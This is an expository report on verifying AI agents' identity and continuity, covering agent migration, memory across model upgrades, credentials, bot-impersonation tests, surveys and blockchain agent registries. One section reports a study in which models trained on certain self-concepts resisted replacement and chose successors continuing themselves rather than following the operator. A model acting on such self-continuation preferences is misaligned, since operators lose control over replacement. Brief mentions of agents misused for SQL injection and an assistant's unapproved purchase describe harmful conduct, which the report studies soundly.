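None of the three rules stops a secret copy that has working credentials and never registers or uses the log. Zhao and Zhao exclude such copies from their guarantees and note that stopping them requires outside services to refuse the credentials. A message counter could help the purchasing agent detect such a copy. If the sales agent numbers and signs all its messages, two copies that don't coordinate will eventually use the same number for different messages.

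### Moving an agent without splitting it

Enoch, an open-source program by Zhao and Zhao, shows how a controlled move can work. They define a persistent agent by three parts, which Enoch stores separately. The *identity record* contains the agent's name, relationships and values. The *memory* includes its unfinished work. The *body* is a particular version of its code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the program that runs it, the machine and the chat accounts can all be replaced. Anyone can download Enoch's body, but a copy without the original identity record and memory is a new agent.

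A move has six steps:

1. The old installation stops taking work, and Enoch raises a number called the authority epoch. Programs with an older number may no longer act for the agent.
2. Enoch saves a checkpoint that lists the versions of the three parts and any unfinished tasks.
3. The new installation checks the digests, the recorded lineage and whether it has the tools that the tasks require.
4. It connects to its own model and accounts.
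5. It loads the identity record, memory and body, and opens fresh sessions.
6. After a final check, it takes over under a higher epoch and resumes the tasks.

When an agent moves, the versions of its identity record and body must stay the same. Its memory may grow but must continue from the saved memory. An operator who also wants to change the agent's name or code must authorise that separately.

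Zhao and Zhao moved one established agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and finally from Slack to Telegram. The digests of its identity record and memory matched after the moves, and it kept all 22 of its task numbers. In a separate series, they moved new agents from Codex to an assistant called Muse and back partway through a short calculation. All five ordinary round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five comparison runs without a move. Across the whole series, which also included a trial run and a planned breakdown, all 14 installations that had handed over their agent refused to restart it.

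An operator supervised these moves, the calculations were simple, and nobody tried to run a rogue copy. Enoch's own software enforces the refusal to restart, so someone who alters the software or takes the credentials elsewhere can bypass it. A partner outside the supplier's network sees none of these checks, so it would have to learn the current epoch from a source it trusts and reject messages with an older epoch.

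### A new model with old memories

Upgrading the sales agent without changing its key changes none of the results so far. The agent's log mentions the new model only because the supplier chose to record it, and hardware attestation could at best confirm which software started. The purchasing agent might instead ask about something both sides should remember, such as a late delivery in March, but whether the genuine agent can still answer depends on how well the new model uses the old model's memory.

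*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) measured this with 48 invented work histories and 160 questions about each. The answers were random codes, so a model could not guess them from its training. The study used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model turned every history into two kinds of memory, free-form notes and records with a fixed schema, such as "project A – deadline – Friday". Each model then answered the questions from its own memory and from the other model's.

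| Memory | Upgrade | Old model with its own memory | New model with the old model's memory | New model with its own memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama to Qwen | 37.6% | 33.9% | 47.2% |
| Notes | Qwen to Llama | 47.2% | 47.5% | 37.6% |
| Fixed schema | Llama to Qwen | 84.6% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Fixed schema | Qwen to Llama | 98.8% | 84.5% | 84.6% |

Goyal and Ray measured what a new model loses by inheriting a memory instead of building its own. With the fixed schema, it lost almost nothing. With notes, Qwen did 13.3 percentage points worse on Llama's notes than on its own, while Llama did 9.9 points better on Qwen's. This was because Llama wrote poorer notes, which in a preliminary test kept 64.5% of the evidence needed for the answers, compared with 85.6% for Qwen's. Goyal and Ray had predicted an average loss of more than five points for notes, but the loss and the gain roughly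 cancelled out.

The purchasing agent would instead compare the sales agent before and after the upgrade. With notes, accuracy changed little, falling by 3.7 points when the models were swapped in one direction and rising by 0.3 in the other. With the fixed schema, it rose or fell by about 14 points, because Qwen was better than Llama at using the records. So an agent can suddenly remember much more or much less after an upgrade, even if its memory transfers perfectly. With notes, the genuine agent got most questions wrong even before the upgrade, so a verifier that treated each wrong answer as a sign of fraud would constantly reject it.

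Goyal and Ray also tested a system that searches the original transcript for relevant excerpts. It uses an *embedding model*, which converts each excerpt into a list of numbers so that software can find similar texts. Converting all the excerpts with a newer embedding model raised accuracy from 42.6% to 54.5%. When only half were converted, accuracy was 47.5% and the system produced no error message. A sales agent with half-converted excerpts might recall the June order and miss the July one.

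Rewriting damaged notes without the original transcript never brought the new model up to 90% of the accuracy it reached with its own memory. With the transcript, Qwen reached that level for 34 of the 48 histories, but Llama reached it for none because it hit its output limit each time. An operator that wants its agent to keep its past should therefore save the transcripts, although these may contain confidential material.

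The figures come from two small models and scripted histories, and Goyal and Ray designed the schema to fit the events in those histories. Larger models may be better at using each other's notes. *MIGRO* (2026) describes a memory system that passed its contents from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to a larger Ministral model and then to a Gemma model. At each stage, the system gave better answers than keyword search, the recent history alone or no memory. But as memory becomes easier to move, a correct recollection is weaker evidence of which model is answering, and anyone who steals the memory can use it with any model.

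### Where to draw the boundary

Enoch's three-part definition is one option, and philosophers have proposed others. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which part of a language model system, if any, would count as one mind. A verifier doesn't need to decide whether the sales agent has a mind, but whether it is still the same agent depends on which of the parts they discuss the verifier treats as the agent.

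If the individual is the model, the upgrade replaced the sales agent. If it is the hardware, one conversation may involve several individuals, because a provider can process one message in New York and the next in Texas. A single processor may also serve many customers at once. If it is a *virtual instance*, the model as it runs in one conversation, the purchasing agent has met a new individual in every conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers prefers the *thread*, a series of virtual instances that carry on the same conversation one after another. A thread can survive a change of model halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on the *persona*, the character that a model adopts. One is the persona within a single conversation, and the other is the persona wherever the same model adopts it.

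Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one moment of a conversation with the next, and that this is too little for a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores internal results for each earlier word, or part of a word, and reuses them. By their count, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 such links when it processes the 101st item in a text. They take this as support for the virtual instance over the thread, even when the model changes. A successor that receives the full transcript still has to compute its own internal results from the beginning.

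For the parts order, the purchasing agent can use several definitions of "the same agent" at once. It can tie the contract to the supplier's authority, an unfinished negotiation to the thread, and what it has learned about the other agent's habits to the model and its instructions.

### What agents count as themselves

The purchasing agent could also ask the sales agent whether it is the same one as before, but even a genuine agent may give a poor account of its lineage. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, installed 16 invented identities on each of three versions of GPT-5.6. All 48 agents named their immediate predecessor when asked for it directly, but only one did when asked for a short self-description that included where it came from. In 39 of the 48 descriptions, the agent gave the label of its software body. Each agent answered each question once, and all were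 fresh installations, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to an agent that has moved.

Training can also change what an agent regards as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five ideas of what "I" refers to: the weights, the running instance, the model family, the goal or the preferences. The dialogues described when that self continues or ends, but expressed no wishes about it. They then told each model about another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether that deployment was the same self. They also proposed shutting the model down and giving its work either to an identical deployment or to an unrelated one.

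| What "I" refers to | Says the identical deployment is itself | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Running instance | 0% | 11% | 5% |

Models accepted the other deployment as the same self in anywhere from 0% to 83% of their answers, even though the facts about it were the same each time. The purchasing agent can therefore learn something about the sales agent's training from its answer, but very little about its lineage. The 39% for the model family partly reflects wording, since many of the negative answers described both deployments as members of one larger self.

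Hao and Ho then let the models decide how to set up a more capable successor. In 96% of answers, models without the added training chose a successor that follows the operator. In 43% to 48% of answers, models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to make the successor their own continuation. All of these were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and the models could not act on them. Hao and Ho trained each version only once. Still, the results are a reason for the supplier's staff, not the sales agent, to control the next key and approve any successor.

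### Conduct after the handover

Suppose the supplier authorises each change, no key leaks, no second history exists, and the memory arrives complete. The purchasing agent can then conclude that the contract still stands, that the supplier answers for the new version's invoices, and that no outsider has taken over the name, but not that the new version will act like the old one. In their work on moving agents, Zhao and Zhao warn that an authorised successor may behave differently, and that an unauthorised copy may answer questions about its identity correctly. A complete history can also be false. He and Yu acknowledge that their kernel can approve a false memory, so if the old agent recorded the wrong discount in March, its successor inherits the error even though the record of where it came from is intact.

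If mistakes are independent and equally likely on every order, with probability p, the chance that the old version would handle 200 orders without a serious mistake is (1 − p)^200. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1.5%, so after 200 good orders the purchasing agent can be fairly confident that the old version's error rate was no higher than that. The new version may have a different error rate. If the purchasing agent counts only orders since the upgrade, ten good ones rule out, with the same confidence, only error rates above about 26%.

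Starting from zero is probably too strict, because the supplier has kept the instructions and tools and has an interest in a smooth change. But Goyal and Ray measured recall, and Zhao and Zhao tested stored state and simple calculations in their moves, so neither measured how much earlier good conduct carries over. The manufacturer could keep the contract in force, lower the limit on the value of orders the sales agent may confirm on its own, and raise it again as the new version builds a record.

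## Who vouches for the agent: credentials in field tests and surveys

After the upgrade, the purchasing agent can judge the supplier by the supplier's statements and by its own past orders. A new customer would have only the statements. Either could also turn to a third party that knows the supplier. A *credential* is a statement about an agent signed by a third party, the *issuer*. The World Wide Web Consortium has defined a format for *verifiable credentials*. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the holder keeps them in a digital wallet and presents them directly to verifiers, without a central identity provider.

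### From issue to check

Suppose a trade association issues a credential for the supplier's sales agent. It might contain the following:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The trade association |
| Holder | The sales agent, with public key K1 |
| Claims | Acts for the supplier; may accept orders of up to $20,000 |
| Period of validity | 1 October to 31 December |
| Status | Entry 48,213 on the association's revocation list |
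| Signature | The association's, over everything above |

Before signing, the association should look up the supplier in the official company register, phone its head office to confirm the limit on orders, and have the agent sign a challenge to show it holds the private half of K1.

When the purchasing agent later asks for proof, the sales agent sends a copy of the credential and signs a fresh challenge. The purchasing agent then checks that:

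1. the association is on its list of trusted issuers;
2. the association's signature fits the text of the credential;
3. the signature on the challenge fits the public key in the credential;
4. the credential has not expired;
5. the association has not revoked it;
6. the claims cover this order.

The third check binds the credential to its holder. Every customer receives a copy of the credential, so without this check any of them could pose as the sales agent.

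Revocation cancels a credential before its expiry date, for example when a key is stolen. Say a thief copies the private half of K1 at nine on Monday morning. The supplier notices at nine on Wednesday, and the association updates its list an hour later. If the purchasing agent downloads the list once a day, it may accept the thief until ten on Thursday, 73 hours after the theft. Instant updates would save at most 25 of those hours, because the first 48 passed before anyone noticed. Credentials that last an hour don't solve this either if the thief can renew them with the stolen key.

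How a verifier checks for revocation also affects privacy. If the purchasing agent asks the association about one credential at a time, the association learns who trades with whom. Downloading the whole status list avoids this. With one bit per credential, a list covering 131,072 credentials takes up only 16 kilobytes.

A credential could also cover the model. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposed framework that puts a digest of the model's parameters and the software version into the agent's identity document, so any change to the model invalidates the identity. The supplier would then have had to register its upgrade before the sales agent could pass another check, but it would also have to register every minor correction.

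### Valid signatures on a worthless claim

Suppose an impostor makes a new key pair and pays a website $20 for a credential stating that the key belongs to the supplier's official sales agent. The website verifies only the payment. The website's signature is valid, the impostor can sign any challenge, and the credential is neither expired nor revoked, so only the list of trusted issuers can stop the impostor.

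The impostor could also go to an honest laboratory that tests how well agents resist prompt injection. The laboratory runs 500 attacks, none succeeds, and it issues a credential with that result. The credential is accurate, and the laboratory may well belong on the list, but the result doesn't show whether the agent works for the supplier. Software that only counted valid credentials would wrongly accept the impostor. The purchasing agent's list therefore has to record which claims the agent accepts from each issuer, such as test results from the laboratory and company membership from the trade association.

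The length of the list matters too, because an impostor needs a credential from only one issuer on it. If each of 20 issuers independently has a 1% chance per year of certifying an impostor as the supplier's agent, the chance that at least one does in a given year is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. With three issuers, it is about 3%. But with a shorter list, the purchasing agent turns away more honest agents whose credentials come from other issuers.

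### Web Bot Auth and its limits

Websites have a simpler problem than the purchasing agent, since they often only need to identify which company's agent is visiting. Most rely on the *user-agent string*, a line of text that a visiting program sends to name itself, but anyone can copy that text.

Web Bot Auth, a protocol under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, replaces this line with a signature. The agent's provider publishes its public keys on its own domain and signs parts of each web request, including the address of the site and the time. The site fetches the public key to check the signature. According to Biometric Update, this check verifies the agent's provider but doesn't establish whether the user authorised a particular action.

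An example in Biometric Update's *Indicio*, from a webinar by the digital credentials company Indicio, shows why that matters. A traveller called Sarah gives her household's AI assistant the login for her frequent-flyer account so it can watch fares. One night the assistant spends 120,000 of her miles on a booking she never approved. Her husband may have asked it about flights, or an intruder may have taken over the account. If the assistant's provider had signed the request, the airline would know which company's software sent it, but the signature would be valid in either case.

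Attackers have already exploited genuine agents. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* reports that they used ChatGPT's infrastructure for an SQL injection, which hides database commands in an ordinary-looking request to a site. Checking the provider would have correctly shown that the request came from OpenAI.

### Tying an agent to a person or a firm

Indicio wants to connect each agent to someone whose identity an institution has already checked. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* describes how its model would handle a request for an aisle seat at no more than $1,500. If Sarah were the traveller, the purchase would go roughly like this:

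1. A government, bank or airline issues Sarah a credential, such as a digital version of her passport, which she keeps on her phone.
2. Sarah tells her agent what she wants. The agent can run in the cloud, but it has to ask her phone for authority to buy.
3. The phone signs a *mandate* that ties together the amount, the airline and the transaction, so that nobody can reuse it for another purchase.
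4. The agent presents the mandate and proof of Sarah's credential, and signs with its own key.
5. The airline checks the signatures, looks up the issuer on a list of trusted issuers, and makes sure that Sarah hasn't withdrawn the agent's authority.

A mandate to watch fares would not have covered the 120,000 miles, so the airline could have refused the request without working out who made it.

The same idea can connect an agent to a firm. An official register vouches for the supplier, and the supplier signs a mandate for its sales agent. In a report summarised by Biometric Update, the World Bank recommends that each grant of authority record who granted it, which agent received it, whom the agent acts for, what the agent may do and within what limits, how long the grant lasts, whether it is still in force, and whether the agent may pass it on. The bank also found that ways of proving an agent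 represents a company still need work.

So far, Indicio has demonstrated an AI agent checking a person's credential without human review. Having agents identify each other and establish delegated authority remains a goal. Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin have gone further with a prototype in which agents from different organisations used credentials to establish trust. The prototype shows that the steps can work together, but it doesn't show that they would withstand attackers or careless users.

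Carelessness is a serious risk because the mandate depends on Sarah's approval. An executive at iProov, which sells face recognition, points out in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) that a password or passkey alone doesn't show whether a person or the agent gave the approval. His company proposes a live face check. But NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that people who receive many approval requests begin to approve them by habit, and a face check would show that Sarah was present but not that she read the terms.

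### A fake ChatGPT on 698,214 websites

DataDome, whose products detect bots and verify agents, sent requests to 698,214 reachable websites under a false identity. The requests carried the user-agent string of ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches web pages for ChatGPT users. OpenAI publishes the internet addresses the real program uses, so every site could have detected the false identity by checking the sender's address. DataDome reports that 79.7% of the sites let the request through and 17.8% stopped it, but does not account for the other 2.5%.

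DataDome concludes that nearly 80% of websites can't tell a legitimate AI agent from an attacker. The test doesn't establish that, because many sites let everyone in. To find out what the name achieved, the researchers would have had to compare a site's responses to three visitors:

| Unknown bot | Fake ChatGPT | Real ChatGPT | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | The site is open to all |
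| Blocked | Admitted | Admitted | The false name works |
| Blocked | Blocked | Admitted | The site verifies the name |
| Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | The site rejects bots in general |

DataDome reports results only for the fake request, so the 79.7% combines sites that trusted the name with sites that admit anyone, and the 17.8% combines sites that verify with sites that reject all bots. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) adds that most sites gave no sign of treating the fake request differently from human visitors, which suggests that many ignored the name.

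Admitting an impostor to a public product page does little harm. Granting it privileges is more serious, and DataDome says many security systems apply looser limits to well-known AI agents. DataDome's test measured only whether sites blocked, challenged or admitted the request.

The traffic report also includes figures on impersonation. In February 2026, DataDome found 16.4 million requests across its customers' sites that falsely claimed to come from Meta's data-collection program, and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT-User. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, with fakes making up just under 2.4% of all requests in its name. These counts include only the fakes that DataDome detected, and its customers may attract more attackers than other sites. Still, most visitors using a well-known name were apparently genuine, although few sites would have stopped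 impostors.

DataDome also states that 80% of AI agents don't properly identify themselves, by which it means using published addresses or a protocol such as Web Bot Auth. It doesn't state in the article how many agents it examined. The company has an interest in alarming figures, and both of its articles end by inviting readers to scan their sites with its tool.

### What companies report about their own agents

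The survey figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% for shared API keys and 21.9% for agents with their own identities, have circulated widely and lost some detail. The Nexus Guard gives more exact wording in *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials*, where 45.6% of technical teams rely on shared keys for authentication between agents and 21.9% treat agents as independent entities with their own access rights. These look like answers to separate questions, so a team could belong to both groups.

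The Nexus Guard credits the figures to a report by AGAT Software, while Claw Times, citing VentureBeat, credits the 45.6% to a survey by the software company Gravitee. The two articles almost certainly describe the same survey, because both also state that 25.5% of deployed agents can create and instruct other agents. Gravitee (2026) presents the research as part of its *State of AI Agent Security 2026* report, in a press release that also promotes its platform for managing agents. The methodology note in Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* names an outside polling firm that worked for the company.

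The Nexus Guard describes the survey's sample as over 900 executives and practitioners, while Biometric Update's article on Indicio's whitepaper describes it as more than 1,600 technical leaders. For a random sample, the 95% margin of error on the 45.6% figure would be about 3.3 percentage points with 900 people and 2.4 with 1,600, so the difference in size matters little by itself. How the pollsters chose the respondents matters more, because a larger sample doesn't correct for biased selection.

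Another weakness of self-report is that respondents may not know the answer. In the same survey, only 24.4% of organisations had full visibility into which of their agents communicate with each other. "Shared" is also ambiguous, since one team may share a key among fifty copies of the same agent and another among agents with different tasks. And because the survey counts teams, a company with three agents gets the same weight as one with three thousand.

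A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, supports this. Strata, which sells identity software, commissioned it. Respondents most often used static API keys, usernames with passwords, and shared service accounts. Only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents. Without such a register, a supplier would struggle to tell the purchasing agent whether a particular sales agent was its own, or to revoke every credential of an agent it had shut down.

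The two surveys make it likely that shared and long-lived secrets are common, but they don't give a reliable percentage. They also can't show how often impostors have used such secrets. Measuring that would require incident records.

### The official work in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to look for common rules. On 5 February 2026, its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invited comments until 2 April. The paper proposes a project, not a standard, and its questions include how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' credentials.

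Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, said at a conference that the centre had received around 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Respondents disagreed on whether to adapt existing standards or design new ones, and the larger camp preferred to adapt. The centre has since released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and now takes feedback continuously. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.)

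Many companies that answer such consultations sell the products they recommend. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises a parallel NIST consultation on agent security, in which Okta, Cloudflare and others called for unique, verifiable credentials that operators can revoke at machine speed. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposed a domain-based naming service for agents. These companies' advice may still be sound, but agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among their customers would be.

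NIST drew on the comments for a blog post in August. It warns that people are sharing their own passwords with agents, which makes it impossible to tell the person's actions from the agent's. Companies can address much of this with existing standards, but consumers' agents are harder to manage because a shop or airline has little control over how its customers set them up.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out ten principles on NIST's behalf in October. Under these principles, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten. It plans to test products in its laboratory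 and publish a practice guide, so for now the purchasing agent has no official scheme it could require the supplier to follow.

### Should every agent have a person behind it?

The main argument for tying every agent to a person or firm is that somebody has to answer for any damage it does. Persona (2026), a company that sells identity checks, wants every action an agent takes to be traceable to the verified human or organisation that authorised it. The rule would also make it harder for a fraudster to discard a bad reputation by starting a new agent after each complaint. One person can start a thousand agents in an afternoon but can't easily obtain a thousand passports, so a verifier could recognise the agents as one person's.

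The drawback is that services could link a person's activities. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer knowing. That request reveals far more than a record of visits to airline websites would. Flanagan also mentions people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate. Under a universal rule, they would have to identify themselves to read pages that others can read anonymously.

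Issuers and the keepers of lists would also gain power. Indicio argues that a company running a central list of agents could see every booking Sarah makes and charge for each check, and that a failure of its servers could disable her agent. Indicio prefers decentralised lists of approved issuers, but its model also lets an issuer that has paid for an identity check charge others for the result. Whoever keeps such a list decides which issuers are accepted. Browser makers used this power in 2011, after an intruder obtained hundreds of false certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. They removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went bankrupt within weeks. The removal protected users but also invalidated the certificates of DigiNotar's honest customers, including Dutch government sites.

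Technical measures can reduce the loss of privacy. With *selective disclosure*, the holder reveals only some of the claims in a credential. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For instance, it could show that Sarah may spend at least $1,500 without revealing her limit. Sarah's agent could also use a different key with each business, so that the airline and the hotel can't match their records by key. The businesses might still match the records by her name, travel dates or payment card.

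A universal rule is also unnecessary for many purposes. Flanagan points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority without knowing which person granted it. Assigning liability doesn't always require a new credential either. Delta lets agents book through customers' accounts and holds the customers responsible, whereas United announced in November that it would block unauthorised agents after unintended purchases and account changes. For the parts order, the manufacturer needs to know which company it is dealing with, but the name of the employee who started the sales agent would add little. The supplier can keep that name in its own records in case of a dispute.

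The supplier could likewise give its sales agent a separate key for each customer. The purchasing agent would see the same key every month and so could recognise the sales agent, but customers couldn't tell from the keys that they deal with the same agent. They also couldn't easily pool what they know about its behaviour.

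## What the agent has done before: evidence from registries and platforms

Customers who know they are dealing with the same sales agent can share information about it. A *behavioural record* is whatever they have stored about its past dealings, from one customer's order history to a public list of ratings. The purchasing agent can use this record to predict how the sales agent will behave, since an agent that handled 200 orders correctly will probably handle the next one correctly too. It can also use the record to recognise the sales agent, which should know details of those orders that a stranger doesn't.

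A record that helps identify an agent may be poor for predicting its behaviour, and vice versa. An impostor can read a public list of ratings, so knowing what is on it doesn't prove identity. Knowing about a price correction that the two agents settled privately in March is better evidence of who is writing, but a single event predicts little. Prediction also depends on recognition, because the 200 orders are a reason to trust the sender only if the sender handled them.

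### First-hand and second-hand records

The purchasing agent's own order history is a *first-hand* record. It contains delivery dates, invoices and complaints that the manufacturer's systems stored at the time. To forge it, an impostor would have to break into those systems or trick the purchasing agent into saving false memories. The history also shows how the sales agent treats this customer, which may differ from how it treats a larger or smaller one.

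Ratings from other customers are *second-hand*. They cover many more agents than a customer's own experience does. A manufacturer with 40 suppliers knows only 40 sales agents directly, and a new customer has no history with any of them. But a forger can fake ratings without breaking into any system, by posing as a satisfied customer, or as many if one isn't convincing.

### One party with many names

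John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, analysed this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He distinguished an *entity*, such as a person or a company, from an *identity*, the name it presents to others. A verifier on a network receives only messages, so it can't see how many entities are behind the names. *Sybil identities* are names that look independent but belong to one entity.

A verifier could require proof that each name has its own computer. It might send puzzles to 50 supposed customers at the same moment and allow one minute, just enough for an ordinary machine to solve one. Douceur showed that a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest machine the verifier admits can answer for ρ names, rounded down. A server 50 times as fast as an ordinary machine could therefore pose as all 50 customers. If the verifier tests the names at different times, such as one on Monday and another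 on Tuesday, a single ordinary machine can pass for any number of customers.

Letting accepted names vouch for new ones makes the problem worse. If the verifier admits anyone whom three accepted names support, a party that gets three names in can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about equal resources and coordination. An issuer that checks passports or company registers can act as this authority. Requiring computing time or a fee for each name only limits a party to as many names as its resources allow.

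Some recent designs for AI agents don't even impose that limit. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a register that admits an agent if its address is new, the required fields aren't empty and its public key has the right format.

### Why newcomers start with little trust

Having many names also helps a party escape its past. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied this in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), using a game in which many players meet repeatedly in random pairs. In each meeting, a player can cooperate or cheat. A player gains more from that meeting by cheating, but two cheats do worse than two cooperators. Everyone can see the history attached to a name. Players eventually leave and newcomers replace them, and players occasionally cheat by mistake.

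When names are permanent, players can deter cheating by refusing to cooperate with known cheats. If new names are free, a cheat can return under one and nobody can tell it from an honest newcomer, so players must treat both alike. Punishment then deters cheating only if newcomers do worse than players with a good record. Friedman and Resnick described an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone) in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. They proved that no other equilibrium achieves significantly more cooperation.

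This result depends on the occasional mistakes. Without them, the players could trust every newcomer and threaten to distrust all newcomers permanently as soon as anyone cheats. The threat would keep everyone honest, so the players would never have to carry it out. With mistakes, somebody would soon trigger the permanent distrust by accident.

Distrusting newcomers penalises honest ones too. Friedman and Resnick considered an entry fee, which would allow others to trust newcomers at once but shut out honest players who earn too little to pay it. They also proposed free pseudonyms that nobody can replace. A trusted intermediary would give each person exactly one name per marketplace, using signatures that prevent the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. This would protect privacy, but it needs an authority of the kind Douceur described.

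### The price at which starting again stops paying

An example shows how high an entry fee would have to be. A sales agent charges $1,000 per order, in advance. Parts and delivery cost $850, so it earns $150 if it delivers and $1,000 if it keeps the money without delivering. The example assumes that every cheated buyer leaves a bad rating, that nobody buys from a seller with one, and that buyers fully trust newcomers. After each order, there is a 95% chance that the seller will want to sell again.

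If a new name is free, the seller does best by cheating every buyer. With an entry fee *c*, cheating still brings in an extra $850 now, but the seller must pay *c* if it wants to continue. Cheating stops paying once 0.95*c* exceeds $850, which means a fee of about $895. In general, if *g* is the gain from cheating, *h* the honest profit and δ the probability of selling again, the fee must satisfy

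c > (g − h)/δ.

If only half of the cheated buyers leave a rating, the seller needs a new name half as often, and the fee has to rise to about $1,790.

Buyers could charge dues instead. For example, they could pay a newcomer only after delivery, and only the $850 it costs to fill the order, so that it can't run off with the money or make a profit. Seven such orders are enough to deter cheating, because they reduce the seller's expected profit by slightly more than the $850 it gains by cheating. The reduction is about $860, allowing for the chance that the seller leaves early. Honest newcomers also have to fill seven orders without profit.

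### The three ERC-8004 registries

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registers of AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain together, and that anyone can read and add to for a small fee. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, presented the idea in August 2025 as a way for A2A agents to find and trust partners outside their own organisation. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, describes three registries:

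- The *Identity Registry* gives each agent a number and links it to a registration file with the agent's name, description and contact addresses, such as the location of its Agent Card. The number is a non-fungible token, a unique entry in the ledger that its owner can transfer to someone else.
- The *Reputation Registry* stores ratings. A reviewer can add labels and a link to a file with details, including proof of payment.
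- The *Validation Registry* records independent checks. An agent asks a validator to examine a piece of work, and the validator returns a result from 0 to 100. It might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or rely on an attestation from a trusted execution environment.

In both drafts, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could rate it. By Ethereum's own account, this only partly prevents abuse, since a fake agent can still authorise fake clients. The version in use drops the requirement and lets anyone rate an agent except its registered owner and the owner's authorised operators. An agent can no longer block bad ratings by withholding authorisation, but a rival that was never a client can leave them.

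The scale also changed from the draft, which set scores from 0 to 100. The live registry accepts almost any number, positive or negative, and reviewers use labels to indicate what it measures. Chain.Love's *erc-8004-contracts*, the documentation for one adaptation of the code, mentions percentages, response times and dollar amounts. An average of all an agent's entries may therefore be meaningless.

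### Who registers, and who rates

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch on 29 January 2026 until 13 May. They found no Validation Registry operating on any of the three chains, and Chain.Love describes that part of the standard as still under discussion.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
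|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose ratings all come from flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

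Most of the 173,473 registrations are not working agents. On Ethereum, 53% never linked to a registration file, and 446 bulk transactions created almost half of the entries. The top 1% of wallets (accounts on the blockchain) own 58.5% of the agents there. Such concentration is not necessarily a sign of fraud. On Base, for example, a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

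The ratings rarely come with evidence of a transaction. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a reference to a task. Xiong and colleagues also found that 93.8% of reviewers on Base had not sent anyone the type of transfer that agents there commonly use for payments. Some of these reviewers may have used a free service or paid in another way, so this doesn't prove that their ratings are fake. But a buyer can't tell which of them ever dealt with the agent.

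To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced who had first put money into each reviewer's wallet and grouped the wallets that led back to the same source. A shared source suggests common control but doesn't prove it, since a currency exchange, for instance, may be the first source of money for many unrelated customers. *AgentValve* (2026), which proposes a way to limit agents' payments, cites the same figures but more cautiously calls the groups "candidate coordinated campaigns".

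Some groups of reviewers show clearer signs of coordination. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. Only one of these wallets made any further transactions. On BNB Smart Chain, a single source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents.

For agents that also had ratings from other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11.0 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. Some groups may be trying to damage competitors, or running automated tests with no interest in the result. The measurements don't show why anyone wrote the ratings, or whether a buyer lost money by relying on them.

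### What a false reputation costs

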